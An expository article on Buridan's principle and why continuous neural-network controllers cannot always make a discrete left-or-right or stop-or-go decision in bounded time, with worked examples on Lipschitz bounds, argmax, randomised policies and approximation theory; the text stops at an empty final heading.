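# Representing discrete decisions with continuous neural controllers in bounded time

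## The question and the ideas it needs

A car is driving towards a tree in the middle of the road. It can pass safely on either side, but the rule that steers it has to settle on one side before the car arrives. *Buridan's Principle* (Lamport, 1984) uses this case to illustrate the claim that no mechanism can make a discrete decision from a continuous range of inputs within a bounded time. The claim rests on continuity, meaning that small changes in the starting point lead to small changes in the result. Most neural networks compute continuous functions, and engineers now train such networks to drive cars and move robot arms. This raises the question of whether a continuous learned function can choose reliably between left and right before the deadline.

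*Imitation Learning of Avoidance Modes for Efficient Multimodal Model Predictive Control* (2026) deals with a planner that must pass each vehicle in its way on one side or the other. A path to the left of an obstacle cannot be gradually bent into a path to the right without crossing the obstacle. With N relevant obstacles there are 2^N combinations of sides, or eight for three obstacles. The expert planner in that work computes a path for each combination and keeps the one with the lowest objective value. The steering angle is continuous, so the discreteness comes from the task. Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024) describe the same problem in *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, with one obstacle in the centre of a road. A car that starts on the left should steer left, and a car that starts on the right should steer right. For a car in the middle, a continuous rule may blend the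 two actions and steer straight at the obstacle.

### Controllers, functions and deadlines

A *controller* is a rule that turns sensor readings, or an estimate of the system's state, into an action. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns such a rule from rewards, it is usually called a *policy*. For the car, the rule might take the offset x and return a steering angle. The offset is how far the car is to the right of the tree, in metres, and is negative if the car is to the left.

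The controller and the car form a *closed loop*, in which steering changes the offset and the new offset then changes the steering. Caltech's summary of a textbook chapter describes feedback as two dynamical systems connected so that each influences the other.

A function f is *continuous* if small enough changes in its input change its output by as little as desired. In symbols, for every input x and every tolerance ε > 0 there is a distance δ > 0 such that |x − y| < δ guarantees |f(x) − f(y)| < ε. The rule "steer by 0.5 radians for each metre of offset" is continuous. Keeping the offset within 2 centimetres of a given value keeps the steering within 0.01 radians of the corresponding angle, and a similar distance exists for any other tolerance. The rule "full right if the offset x is above zero, otherwise full left" is not continuous at x = 0, because offsets on either side of zero produce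 opposite extremes however close together they are.

A continuous function can be arbitrarily steep. Its *Lipschitz constant* measures how steep it gets. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the standard condition, ‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ K‖u − v‖ for all inputs u and v, and the constant is the smallest K that satisfies it. The gentle steering rule above has K = 0.5 radians per metre. A rule that swings from 0.5 radians left to 0.5 radians right across one centimetre of offset is still continuous, with K = 100 radians per metre, while a rule that jumps between those angles has no finite K.

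A *connected set* is one that cannot be split into two separate open pieces. The offsets from one metre left to one metre right form a connected set, because a car can move between any two of them through all the values in between. A *discrete output* is a choice from a list of separate values, such as third or fourth gear, with nothing between them. The set {left, right} is therefore not connected, although the set of offsets the choice depends on is.

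*Bounded time* means that one limit, fixed in advance, holds for every input. A car travelling at 15 metres per second, 30 metres from the tree, has two seconds to decide, minus the time the swerve takes. A rule that takes 1/|x| seconds to produce an answer, where x is the offset in metres, finishes for every offset except zero. But no single limit covers all those offsets, because the time grows without bound as the offset approaches zero. At one millimetre, it is already 1,000 seconds. The car's deadline depends on it keeping its speed. Lamport treats separately the case of a driver who can stop before the tree and then take as long as the decision needs.

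### Why a standard network is continuous

A *feedforward network* passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming list of numbers by a matrix of learned weights, adds a list of constants, and then applies a fixed curve, the *activation function*, to every number:

z_i = σ(W_i z_{i−1} + b_i)

z_{i−1} is the previous layer's output, W_i holds the weights, b_i holds the constants, and σ is the activation function. Two common choices are ReLU, which is max(0, x), and tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Both are continuous, although ReLU has a corner at zero. Multiplying by a matrix and adding constants are also continuous operations, so the network, as a chain of continuous steps, is continuous too. Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022) state this in *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* for all feedforward networks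 whose activation functions have a finite Lipschitz constant. "Smooth" in the opening question is used loosely to mean "without jumps", since a ReLU network has many corners.

By the same reasoning, when one function feeds another, the Lipschitz constant of the combination is at most the product of their constants. Luo and colleagues list a constant of 1 for both ReLU and tanh, so the bound for a network depends only on its matrices. A matrix's constant is its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. If three layers can stretch their inputs by factors of at most 2, 3 and 1.5, the network's constant is at most 9. The actual constant is often lower, because the direction that one layer stretches most need not be the direction that the next layer stretches most.

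Transformers, the networks behind language models and many recent robot policies, are built around self-attention, an operation that weighs the parts of an input against one another. Luo and colleagues explain that self-attention usually has no single Lipschitz constant valid for all inputs, because the bound grows with the size of the input and the length of the sequence. It does have a finite constant within any bounded region, which is enough to make it continuous.

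Standard neural networks are continuous, but some others are not. Mali (2026), in *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference*, built a camera unit that detects zebra crossings with a *binarized* network, which restricts weights and internal signals to two values. Each hidden unit compares a sum with a threshold and outputs one of the two values, so jumps occur at every hidden layer.

### From scores to an action

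A standard network that has to pick from a list usually computes one score per option, then picks the highest in a final step called *argmax*. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) describes argmax as a discontinuous function that puts a one at the position of the highest score and zeros everywhere else, with ties broken arbitrarily.

Two ReLU units are enough to show this. Let the score for "left" be max(0, −x) and the score for "right" be max(0, x). One millimetre to the right of the tree, the scores are 0 and 0.001, so argmax returns "right". One millimetre to the left, the scores are swapped and it returns "left". Each score changes by only 0.001 between these positions, but the action reverses. The offset x = 0 is the *decision boundary*, the input at which the preferred action changes. The scores are equal there, so the tie-breaking convention determines the action. A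 threshold can make the same decision from one score, returning "right" if the score is above zero and "left" otherwise.

Softmax, also called softargmax, is a continuous relative of argmax that turns scores into probabilities. Because it avoids the jump, it does not select a single action. One millimetre to the right of the tree, it gives "right" a probability of about 0.50025, so a controller that steered by the weighted average of full left and full right would go almost straight ahead. To get a discrete action from the probabilities, a designer has to add argmax again or a random draw. With a random draw, the input determines only the probability of each action.

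Robot policies can have continuous or discrete outputs, and *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* (Yi, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) compares several of each. In continuous regression, the network predicts the action as a number, and training on squared error pulls the prediction towards the average of the demonstrated actions. If half of the demonstrators went left of an obstacle and half went right from the same position, the average is a path that none of them took. In the discrete alternative, designers divide the range of each action coordinate into bins (512 by default). The network scores every bin, and argmax picks the one with the highest score. The network is still continuous, and the jump between actions comes from the argmax applied to its scores.

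### Representation, computation time and commitment

Whether argmax removes the difficulty depends on which of three questions one is asking, and discussions of the subject often switch between them.

*Representation* concerns which functions a class contains. A class can represent this decision if it contains a function that returns "left" on one side of the boundary and "right" on the other, with a jump between. A ReLU or tanh network can only approximate the jump with a steep slope, but adding argmax to its output produces a true jump. Representation does not involve time, because a mathematical function has no duration.

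*Computation time* concerns whether a single evaluation finishes by a fixed deadline, whatever the input. A feedforward network can meet this requirement because it performs the same number of operations for every input. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) examined a small racing car whose controller had to produce an output every 100 milliseconds. The timing analysis guaranteed an output within 82.83 milliseconds when the program used fixed-point arithmetic. It could not guarantee the deadline with floating-point arithmetic, whose execution time is harder to predict. *Real-Time Neural Network Inference on a Custom RISC-V Multicore Vector Processor* (2024) observes that certification of driver assistance and automated driving requires a worst-case execution time, but the fast processors that usually run networks are designed for good average speed and have features that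 make worst-case analysis difficult. Dedicated hardware can solve these engineering problems.

An evaluation that ends on time may still leave the choice open. Mali's camera unit takes exactly 2,269,477 clock cycles, or 34.04 milliseconds, for every image. It then averages its margin, the distance of the score from a threshold, over the last four frames. It reports a crossing if the average is at least 33, no crossing if it is below −31, and "not sure" in between. On single test images, the margin fell outside that band for 50.8% of the dashcam frames and 40.0% of the street photographs, so the output was "not sure" for about half of the images. Each computation has a strict time limit, but the wait for the first yes or no does not, because the scene may stay ambiguous for any number of frames.

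*Commitment* is a property of the closed loop. The car commits if, as its controller runs repeatedly on fresh readings, it settles on one side early enough to clear the tree. Suppose the controller uses argmax and runs every 100 milliseconds. In the two seconds before the tree it makes 20 choices, each on time and each either "left" or "right". If the offset is near zero and the sensor is noisy, the choices may alternate, leaving the car's offset roughly unchanged. Lamport describes similar behavior in a human driver at a railway crossing, who starts to cross, hesitates, and switches several times between brake and accelerator.

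Failure to commit can also occur within a single prediction. The robot policies that Yi and colleagues study predict a chunk of future actions at once, and the simplest discrete version picks each entry of the chunk separately. When the observation allows two behaviours, some entries can come from one and some from the other. Yi and colleagues call this *factorization error*, and it can arise even when the probabilities for each entry are correct.

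A controller without the jump can also commit to one side from most starting points. Suppose the steering is gentle and continuous and the car begins 10 centimetres to the right. It steers slightly right, which increases the offset, which strengthens the steering. This feedback turns a small initial offset into a clear passage on one side, provided the offset was large enough for the time available. How large it must be depends on the dynamics and can't be worked out from the list of functions a network can represent or the speed of its processor.

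### What different kinds of evidence can settle

A theorem covers every controller that meets its assumptions, including controllers nobody has built. It can prove that some inputs must lead to failure, but it often does not show how many. It does not apply to a system that violates any of its assumptions.

Measurements on circuits can show how long decisions take in a given device and how rare the slow ones are, which a theorem of that kind does not. They cannot establish continuity or unbounded time because, as Lamport argues, both notions involve limits, which no instrument of finite precision can observe. For example, a circuit that has failed to decide for a week might still always decide within a year.

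Simulations and robot trials test the whole closed loop, so they can reveal failures of commitment and help estimate how often they occur for a given controller and distribution of starting positions. But if the dangerous starting positions form a narrow band, random starts will seldom land in it, so the absence of failures is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. For this reason, Zou and colleagues caution that a limited number of random starts cannot fully reflect the safety of a learned policy.

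Formal verification proves a property of one specific network for every input in a region, so it can cover the narrow band of inputs that sampled trials miss. The proof relies on the verifier's model of the vehicle and its sensors, so it applies on the road only as far as that model is accurate.

One well-documented accident report is enough to show that a failure can happen in a real system under real conditions. Accident reports are poor evidence of how often the failure happens, because they seldom record how many similar encounters ended well. They also depend on what the investigators thought to look for. Lamport notes that when a driver dies at a railway crossing and nobody can explain why, people naturally assume that the driver did not see the train or misjudged its speed or distance. Indecision leaves little trace, and an investigator who has never considered it as a cause is unlikely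 to name it.

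## Why a continuous mechanism cannot always decide in time

Buridan's principle is named after Jean Buridan, a fourteenth-century French philosopher. In the problem of Buridan's ass, a donkey stands exactly halfway between two bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer one to the other. Lamport's version relies on continuity alone, not on a lack of reasons. Lamport wrote his paper on the principle in 1984. He recounts that *Science* rejected it after one reviewer praised its philosophical importance and another suspected a joke, and that a long exchange with *Nature* did not lead to publication. The paper appeared in *Foundations of Physics* in 2012.

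### The proof

One bale is at position 0 and the other at position 1. The donkey starts at a point x from 0 to 1, and A_t(x) is its position t seconds later. Lamport assumes that a donkey that reaches a bale stays there, so A_t(0) = 0 and A_t(1) = 1 at every time t. For every other x, A_t(x) is somewhere from 0 to 1.

With the time fixed at, say, one hour, the donkey's position A_t(x) depends only on its start x. The key assumption is that A_t(x) is a continuous function of x. A continuous function that equals 0 at one end of an interval and 1 at the other takes every value in between, so some start x* leaves the donkey at exactly 1/2 after an hour. Continuity also gives a distance δ > 0 such that every start within δ of x* leaves the donkey between 1/4 and 3/4. The *undecided set* is the set of inputs for which the mechanism has not reached a permitted output by the deadline. Here it contains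 an interval at least 2δ wide.

The same steps work for any t, including one long enough for the donkey to starve. The distance δ may shrink as t grows, so the proof gives an interval of starting positions for each deadline, but does not by itself give a single starting position from which the donkey never eats.

The proof does not require the bales to be equal. If one bale is larger, or the donkey tends to go left, the undecided interval moves, but the end points of the full range stay where they were, so an undecided interval must still exist. Similarly, a designer who adds a small bias to a controller to break a tie at one input moves the difficulty to another input.

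*On the Glitch Phenomenon* (Lamport and Palais, 1976) applies the argument to electronic switches by considering the whole history of the output instead of its final value. Engineers in the 1970s often thought that the argument could not apply to such a switch, because it always ends up in one of two separate stable states. The paper treats two histories as close if they nearly agree over a long stretch of time, whatever happens afterwards. For example, a device might have to emit a positive pulse if signal a arrives first and a negative pulse if signal b does. The longer it takes to decide, the longer its output stays flat before the pulse. As the delay grows, the histories with positive pulses and those with negative pulses therefore both approach a flat line, which is the history in which the device never decides. This history connects the two kinds of pulse.

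Their general proof has three steps:

1. The mapping from input histories to output histories is continuous.
2. A continuous path of possible inputs joins any two inputs.
3. No continuous path joins a positive decision to a negative one if every history on the path has to contain a decision before a fixed time r.

The first two steps imply that a continuous path joins the two kinds of output. By the third step, that path must pass through some history with no decision before r. Neighbouring inputs can still lead to opposite final states, but their histories are almost the same up to time r and separate later.

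### How fast the undecided set can shrink

An undecided interval narrower than an atom would not trouble a car designer, so its width matters as much as its existence. Branicky (1993), in *Why You Can't Build an Arbiter*, derived a limit on how quickly it can shrink. Suppose that the state of the closed loop changes at a rate f(x), and that f has Lipschitz constant L, in units of 1/second. Two copies of the system in slightly different states then move apart at a speed of at most L times the distance between them. Their separation can grow exponentially, but no faster:

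|y(t) − z(t)| ≤ |y(0) − z(0)| e^(Lt)

Let D be the smallest distance between a state that counts as "left" at the deadline and a state that counts as "right". Take the two starts at the edges of an undecided interval, one of which just reaches "left" in time while the other just reaches "right". The distance between them must have grown to at least D by time t. Rearranging the inequality gives

width of the undecided interval ≥ D e^(−Lt).

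In a simple model of the car and the tree, the controller moves the car sideways at a speed of L times its offset from the tree's centre. A car that starts at offset x₀ is therefore at x₀e^(Lt) after t seconds. Suppose the car must reach an offset of one metre within two seconds to clear the tree. If L is 2 per second, the car hits the tree whenever it starts within 1.8 centimetres of the centre. If L is 5 per second, that distance falls to 0.045 millimetres. For starts spread evenly over the two metres in front of the tree, the failure rate drops from about one in 55 to one in 22,000.

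A steeper steering rule helps because it raises L, but tyres and steering limit how far a designer can raise it. In this model, the car with L = 5 is already moving sideways at 5 metres per second as it clears the tree, a third of its forward speed of 15 metres per second. The bound does not apply to a rule that jumps from full left to full right, because such a rule has no finite L. But a physical circuit still has to make the comparison that triggers the jump, and the same problem arises in that circuit.

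Branicky's example is an *arbiter*, a device that determines which of two people pressed a button first. The best possible design, up to a constant, keeps a number x that starts at zero. The number rises at one unit per second while only the first person's button is down, and falls at the same rate while only the second person's is. Once both buttons are down, x grows at a rate of Lx until it reaches 1 or −1, which settles the result. If the presses are ε seconds apart, x starts this growth at a distance ε from zero and takes another (1/L) ln(1/ε) seconds to finish. With L = 10 per second, a gap of one millisecond takes 0.69 seconds to resolve, and each further thousandfold reduction in the gap adds another 0.69 seconds.

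This also explains why nobody finds donkeys starved between bales of hay. Suppose a donkey's undecided interval shrinks by a factor of e only once a minute. After a day it has shrunk by a factor of about 10^625. Lamport takes the absence of dead donkeys as a sign that the range of fatal starts is extremely small, and contrasts the days a donkey has with the few seconds a driver has. In the model with L = 2, the interval shrinks by a factor of e only four times in two seconds. The principle is the same in both cases, but the practical risk depends almost entirely on Lt.

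#### Random noise

Lamport argues that noise makes it impossible to starve the donkey on purpose but does not prevent it from starving by accident. Real systems always contain noise, and people often expect it to push a hesitating system off its balance point. For example, nobody can deliberately balance a ball on a knife edge, because small vibrations always knock it off. But if the ball lands in a random position, the vibrations are as likely to hold it up as to knock it down.

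The simple car model shows this exactly. Add a random sideways push w(t), so that the offset changes at a rate of Lx + w(t). For any particular history of pushes, the offset at time t is

x(t) = e^(Lt) (x₀ + N), where N = ∫₀ᵗ e^(−Ls) w(s) ds.

The number N depends on the pushes but not on the starting position. The car is still within a metre of the centre at time t if x₀ lies within e^(−Lt) metres of −N. Noise therefore moves the undecided interval from zero to −N without narrowing it. This helps a car that starts exactly at the centre, because the interval has probably moved away from it, but cars whose starts are spread evenly over a wide range fail about as often as before. Lamport and Palais treat noise as one more unpredictable input, so nobody can tell in advance which starts will cause the delay.

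### The crossing, the tree and the balloon

At a railway crossing without a gate, a driver stops at the sign and then must either cross or wait. Suppose the train arrives at time 0 and the car reaches the sign at time x. If x is long before 0, the car is on the far side of the track when the train arrives, and if x is after 0, the car is still on the near side at time 0. If the car's position at time 0 is a continuous function of x, some arrival time in between puts the car in the middle of the track. Because the track has width, a range of arrival times leaves the car on it at time 0.

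Lamport argues that a crossing gate reduces this risk but cannot remove it. If the driver hesitates while the gate is coming down, the gate can hit the car's roof and slow it enough to leave it in the train's path.

A default action, such as "if in doubt, stop", does not remove the problem, because the driver still has to decide whether there is enough doubt to stop, and doubt varies continuously too. Suppose a controller for the car and the tree goes right whenever the offset is less than 10 centimetres in either direction. The choice is now clear at zero, but a car 10 centimetres to the left is on the boundary between "go left" and "too close to call, so go right". A time limit has a similar effect, because when the time runs out, the mechanism has to distinguish a choice it has just made from one it has almost made.

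Branicky makes the point formally by giving the arbiter a third output that means "I don't know" or "flip a coin". Three separate outputs form a disconnected set just as two do, so the same proof applies. Lamport found a similar mistake in a 2008 *New York Times* article by Charles Seife, who proposed settling very close elections by tossing a coin to avoid disputes over the exact count. If the rule applied to margins under 100 votes, a margin of about 100 votes would lead to a dispute over whether to toss the coin.

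A default works if it applies to every input, since a driver who always waits has no decision to make. However, Lamport points out that nobody will wait at a crossing for an hour because a train is due, or go to the right of a tree at the right-hand edge of the road. The principle covers only decisions where different inputs lead to different outcomes, and most useful controllers make such decisions.

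The tree differs from the crossing because the car can move in two dimensions. If the driver keeps up speed, some starting positions still lead to a crash, as at the crossing. But the driver can instead vary speed continuously with how close the car will come to the tree, slowing more for a nearer pass and stopping short if the car is heading straight for it. At any given time, the positions reached from all the different starting positions then form an unbroken curve that passes on the near side of the tree, so none of them leads to a crash. A driver who has stopped may still take a long time to choose a side, but that delay is harmless unless something else sets a deadline. Lamport judges a long wait here to be much less likely than a crash at full speed.

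The difference is whether the safe outcomes form a connected set. Passing the tree on the left, passing it on the right and stopping short of it together form a connected set, so a continuous mechanism can cover all of them. At the crossing, the track separates the safe positions on the near side from those on the far side. Adding an "undecided" output therefore helps only if the physical states between it and the other options are also safe. Like the driver who can stop, two people walking towards each other in a corridor will not collide, but there is no limit on how long they may step from side to side before they pass.

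An aeroplane's pilot can pass a balloon above, below, on either side or at any angle in between, so the safe outcomes are connected and the choice is not discrete. Lamport shows that some starting positions must still lead to a collision if the aeroplane cannot stop and if starting far enough to one side of the balloon (east, west, above or below) leads to a pass on that side.

A large upright rectangle of starting positions lies south of the balloon, and each start leads to one point in an upright plane through the balloon. The rectangle's four edges are far enough out that the starts along them lead to a closed loop around the balloon. If the rectangle shrinks gradually to a single point, then by continuity the loop also shrinks gradually to a point, and to do that it has to sweep across the balloon. At least one start therefore leads to a collision, and because the balloon has some size,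 so does a region of starts around it.

Always climbing 100 metres does not help, because a pilot who starts 100 metres below the balloon will then hit it. The difficulty here comes from a hole in the set of safe outcomes, rather than a gap between two pieces of it. Theorems about feedback control around obstacles use the same idea.

### Does the physical world meet the assumption?

All of these arguments assume that the state at a later time depends continuously on the starting state. Mathematicians have proved this for systems described by ordinary differential equations, under fairly mild conditions. Lamport and Palais knew of no equally general result for systems described by partial differential equations, which govern quantities spread through space, such as fluids and fields.

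Branicky criticises writers who treat the topological fact about connected sets as the whole proof. A proof must also show that the device is continuous, which is not automatic when the model includes discrete parts. Some reasonable-looking *hybrid models*, which combine differential equations with instantaneous switches, do allow a perfect arbiter. Whether the theorem applies to a controller can therefore depend on how its switch is modelled. It applies if the switch is modelled as a transistor with finite gain, but not if it is modelled as an ideal jump.

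Quantum mechanics may seem to offer a real jump, because some measurements can give only one of a few separate results. Lamport tests this with a device based on the Stern–Gerlach experiment, in which a magnet deflects electrons up or down according to their spin. One magnet sets an electron's spin according to the input, and a second deflects the electron towards one of two detectors. If the input is halfway between its two values, the measured spin is unpredictable but is still either up or down. The device therefore appears to always decide within a fixed period.

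The flaw is that the experimenter has to release the electron from a limited region of space to get an answer within a fixed period. By the uncertainty principle, limiting the electron's position leaves no upper limit on its possible momentum. So there is a small chance that the electron moves so fast that the second magnet barely deflects it, and it flies between the two detectors. Real devices of this kind produce a continuous spread of hits with two peaks, and the probability between the peaks is low but not zero.

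Lamport admits he has no general argument that quantum mechanics obeys the principle. The claim rests on this one device, which Busch, Grabowski and Lahti analysed more carefully in a 1995 book on quantum measurement, with the same result. This evidence is much weaker than the classical proof. The weakness matters little for cars and robots, though, because their sensors and circuits do not make decisions by measuring single electrons.

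Any theory of a real device is an approximation, so no theorem can show that the device would take unlimited time. Lamport and Palais conclude only that if a theory closely approximates a device and implies unbounded delays, the device will occasionally take much longer than usual.

### People as continuous mechanisms

Lamport applies the principle to people, and gives hesitation when a traffic light turns yellow as the most familiar case. He also describes a psychology paper on how long people take to choose between two nearly equal alternatives. Its author derived a formula in which the time goes to infinity as the alternatives become equal. The formula fitted the data perfectly, but the author then drew a curve with a finite peak through the data and did not mention the infinity.

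Philosophers had mostly treated the donkey as a puzzle about free will or about choosing without a reason. More recent work uses the continuity argument to claim that no person, however rational, is guaranteed to decide in time. One proposed consequence is that someone who fails to act because they were still undecided when time ran out may not be responsible for the omission. This excuse doesn't apply to a person who completes an action, since indecision didn't prevent them from acting. Philosophers have also used the argument to reconsider *akrasia*, or acting against one's own better judgement, because a person who fails to do what they judge best may not have finished deciding.

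These conclusions hold only if the human brain satisfies the continuity assumption, which is plausible but unproved. They also concern only what is possible, since the principle does not specify how often someone would fail to decide in time. An excuse that applies once in a trillion decisions would rarely matter when assigning blame.

### Decisions that a program can make

Sherman, Chlipala and colleagues (2018) reach the same limit in *Computable decision making on the reals and other spaces*, which studies programs that calculate with exact real numbers. Such a program can never read all the digits of its input. It works with better and better approximations, such as "between 0.49 and 0.51", and must base its answer on one of them. If it answers "yes" to that approximation, it would give the same answer for any number in the range. The inputs that can produce a "yes" therefore form an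 open set, meaning that all inputs within some small margin of each one can also produce a "yes". The same is true of the inputs that can produce a "no".

An ideal test would always give an answer, so the two open sets would have to cover the whole line. It would also give the same answer to the same input, so the sets could not overlap. But the line is connected, so two non-empty open sets cannot cover it without overlapping. One of the sets must therefore be empty, and the test gives the same answer to every input. In general, every continuous function from a connected space to a discrete one is constant.

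Giving up either requirement makes a decision possible. A *partial* decision may give no answer on some inputs. For example, a program can return "yes" if x > 0 and "no" if x < 0, and run forever if x is zero. Its answers are always correct, but they take longer and longer as x approaches zero, so the program is unsuitable for a controller with a deadline.

A *nondeterministic* decision always gives an answer, but it may give different answers to the same input. Sherman and colleagues choose a tolerance ε and let the program answer "yes" if x > −ε and "no" if x < ε, so both answers are acceptable between −ε and ε. Suppose the question is whether to pass the tree on the right, ε is 1 centimetre, and the true offset x is 0.3 centimetres. If the program first computes that the offset is between −0.5 and 1.5, it answers "yes", because the whole range is above −1. If it uses a different series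 of approximations and first computes that the offset is between −1.5 and 0.5, it answers "no", because the whole range is below 1.

The overlap also limits how much work the program must do. Any range less than 2 centimetres wide lies entirely above −1 or entirely below 1, so the program can always stop once it has narrowed the offset to a range that small. With a single test at zero, no fixed precision is enough for every input, because some offsets will be too close to zero to tell which side they are on.

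This does not contradict Lamport, because the program receives its approximations as finished numbers. A physical device must first convert a continuous voltage or light level into those numbers, and Lamport notes that the same problem occurs in that conversion. The overlapping test bounds the time taken by the computation after the sensor, but not by the sensor.

The program also has to store its answer. If it runs the test twice on an offset inside the overlap, the first result may be "yes" and the second "no". Sherman and colleagues show that the usual logical law "p or not p" may therefore come out false if the program evaluates p separately each time. In a controller, repeating the test at every step could bring back the alternation between left and right that the overlap seemed to remove, so the controller has to choose once and keep that choice.

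### A yellow light with numbers

Sherman and colleagues apply their method to an automated car approaching a junction when the light turns yellow. The car chooses a constant acceleration or deceleration, and it is safe if it is before or past the junction when the light turns red. Because these two outcomes are separate and the possible combinations of position and speed form a connected set, a continuous rule that is always safe would have to make the same choice in every situation. Neither choice always works, because no permitted acceleration gets a car through in time from far enough away, and a car that has already passed the junction cannot go backwards.

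Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second towards a junction 15 metres across when the light turns yellow for 4 seconds. The car, treated as a point, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. It covers 1.5 metres before braking and 15²/(2 × 5) = 22.5 metres while braking, so it can stop if it is at least 24 metres from the junction. If it keeps its speed, it covers 60 metres before the light turns red, so it can clear the junction if it is at most 45 metres away. Between 24 and 45 metres, both choices are safe.

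A continuous rule still fails here. A car 35 metres away stops 11 metres before the junction if it brakes fully. If it does not brake, it is 10 metres past the junction when the light turns red. But if it brakes at between about 1.3 and 3.3 metres per second squared, it is inside the junction at that moment. A rule that changes gradually from no braking for near cars to full braking for distant ones must produce braking in this range at some distance.

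The overlapping test uses the 21 metres in which either choice is safe. A controller could go if its measured distance is below 34.5 metres and stop otherwise. The measurement can then be wrong by up to 10.5 metres in either direction without making the choice unsafe. Near 34.5 metres the controller may choose either action, but both are safe as long as the car completes the one chosen.

The available room depends on the car's speed v. The car can stop if it is at least 0.1v + v²/10 metres away, and it can clear the junction if it is at most 4v − 15 metres away.

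| Speed (m/s) | Can stop from at least (m) | Can go from at most (m) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 m where neither is safe |
| 15 | 24 | 45 | 21 m where both are safe |
| 25 | 65 | 85 | 20 m where both are safe |
| 40 | 164 | 145 | 19 m where neither is safe |

The two distances are equal when v² − 39v + 150 = 0, at speeds of about 4.3 and 34.7 metres per second. Outside that range, there is a gap in which the car can neither stop in time nor clear the junction at a constant speed. This gap exists whether or not the controller is continuous, and no decision rule can remove it.

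Allowing the car to speed up makes the gap smaller. Sherman and colleagues give two conditions under which at least one choice is always available. First, the car must be able to cross the junction from a standstill during the yellow light, which requires an acceleration of about 1.9 metres per second squared in this example. Second, it must not approach faster than a maximum speed, which is about 40.2 metres per second by their formula, assuming an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, no reaction delay, and none of the small safety buffer in their model. Within these limits, their program calculates the acceleration needed to go and the deceleration needed to stop, and uses either one that the car can achieve.

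### Random policies

A controller can also let the same input lead to different actions by choosing at random. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) distinguishes a deterministic policy, which maps each state to one action, from a stochastic policy, which maps each state to a probability distribution over actions and draws one from it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes networks that output the parameters of such a distribution. Randomness helps the policy explore during training, but some tasks also need it for the best possible performance, for example when an opponent could exploit predictable behaviour or when different hidden situations could produce the same observation.

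For a choice between left and right, the distribution is described by a single number p, the probability of going right. The possible values of p, from 0 to 1, form a connected set, so a continuous network can move gradually from "almost certainly left" to "almost certainly right", while each draw is still either left or right. The type of distribution matters, however, because a Gaussian over steering angles has only one peak. If its mean is straight ahead, the most likely action is to drive at the tree.

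*Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* (2023) uses a form of continuity that suits this situation, based on the *total variation* distance between two distributions. This is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. With two actions, it is the difference between the two probabilities of going right. Suppose the probability p of going right is 1/(1 + e^(−x/s)), where x is the offset from the centre and s is 10 centimetres. Then p is 49.75% one millimetre to the left of the centre and 50.25% one millimetre to the right, so the distance is half a percentage point. For a rule that switches from always left to always right at the centre, the distance between the distributions at those two positions is 100 percentage points.

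The drawback is that the controller sometimes chooses the less suitable action near the boundary. With s at 10 centimetres, a car 10 centimetres to the right of the tree goes left 27% of the time, and a car 50 centimetres to the right goes left 0.7% of the time. *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* describes the same effect for an agent moving around an obstacle, where the method that makes the policy continuous also gives it some probability of going round in the "wrong" direction. This matters little if the car has room to pass on either side, but if only one side is open, the car may crash.

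A randomised rule for the yellow light can avoid all risk if its probabilities change only at distances where both stopping and going are acceptable. At 15 metres per second, let the probability of stopping be 0 at distances up to 24 metres, 1 from 45 metres, and (d − 24)/21 at a distance d in between. This is a continuous function of distance, and every action it can produce is safe. A softmax rule always leaves some risk, though it can be small, because its probabilities never reach exactly 0 or 1. Centred on 34.5 metres with s at 1 metre, it would select stopping for a car 24 metres away about once in 36,000 draws. Above 34.7 metres per second, the range of distances where stopping is safe no longer meets the range where going is safe, so no choice of probabilities can make every draw safe.

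A controller that makes a new random draw at every step may fail to commit, just as an argmax controller with a noisy sensor may. If it makes 20 draws before the tree, each with even odds, all 20 agree only about twice in a million runs. *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* describes a related case where a demonstrator follows two loops that meet at a point. A policy that picks a loop at random each time it reaches that point can match how often the demonstrator is in each state and takes each action, but it can also go round the same loop twice in a row, which the demonstrator never does. The controller therefore has to make one draw and store the result, just as it had to store the answer to the overlapping test.

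The random draw does not remove the physical limit either. A program usually makes the draw by generating a random number u between 0 and 1 and going right if u is less than p. For any given u, this is an ordinary threshold on p, and some offset of the car puts p exactly at the threshold. Randomness changes that offset from one draw to the next, as noise does in Lamport's argument. If a digital processor stores both numbers as digits, the comparison finishes on time, but a sensor must already have converted the car's offset into digits.

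## What neural networks can approximate near a jump

The universal approximation theorem, the basis for the claim that neural networks can approximate any function, covers only continuous functions. It therefore does not guarantee that a network can imitate a rule with a jump, such as "full left below zero, full right above", as closely as a designer wishes.

### The universal approximation theorem

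A network with one hidden layer computes a sum of the form

G(x) = c₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + c_Nσ(w_N·x + b_N).

Here x is the list of inputs, N is the number of hidden units, and c_j is the output weight of unit j. In *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, Cybenko (1989) let σ be any continuous function that tends to 0 as its input goes to −∞ and to 1 as its input goes to +∞. Cybenko proved that for every continuous function f on the unit cube (the inputs whose coordinates all lie between 0 and 1) and every ε > 0, some sum G of this form satisfies |G(x) − f(x)| < ε at every x in the cube. The theorem does not limit the number of units or the size of the weights.

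*Approximation theory of the MLP model in neural networks* (Pinkus, 1999) gives a sharper condition: if σ is continuous, these sums can approximate every continuous function on every compact set if and only if σ is not a polynomial. A *compact* set is one that is bounded and includes its boundary. Polynomials fail because if σ has degree m, every such sum is a polynomial of degree at most m, however many units the network has. ReLU and tanh both meet the condition.

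The set has to be compact because a one-layer tanh network levels off to a constant far from zero, so it cannot approximate a function like sin x on the whole real line. Van Nuland extended the theorem to unbounded inputs for functions that tend to zero at infinity. Compactness is a minor restriction for a control engineer, since real sensors have a limited range. The left-or-right rule instead violates the continuity condition.

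### A continuous function must miss a jump

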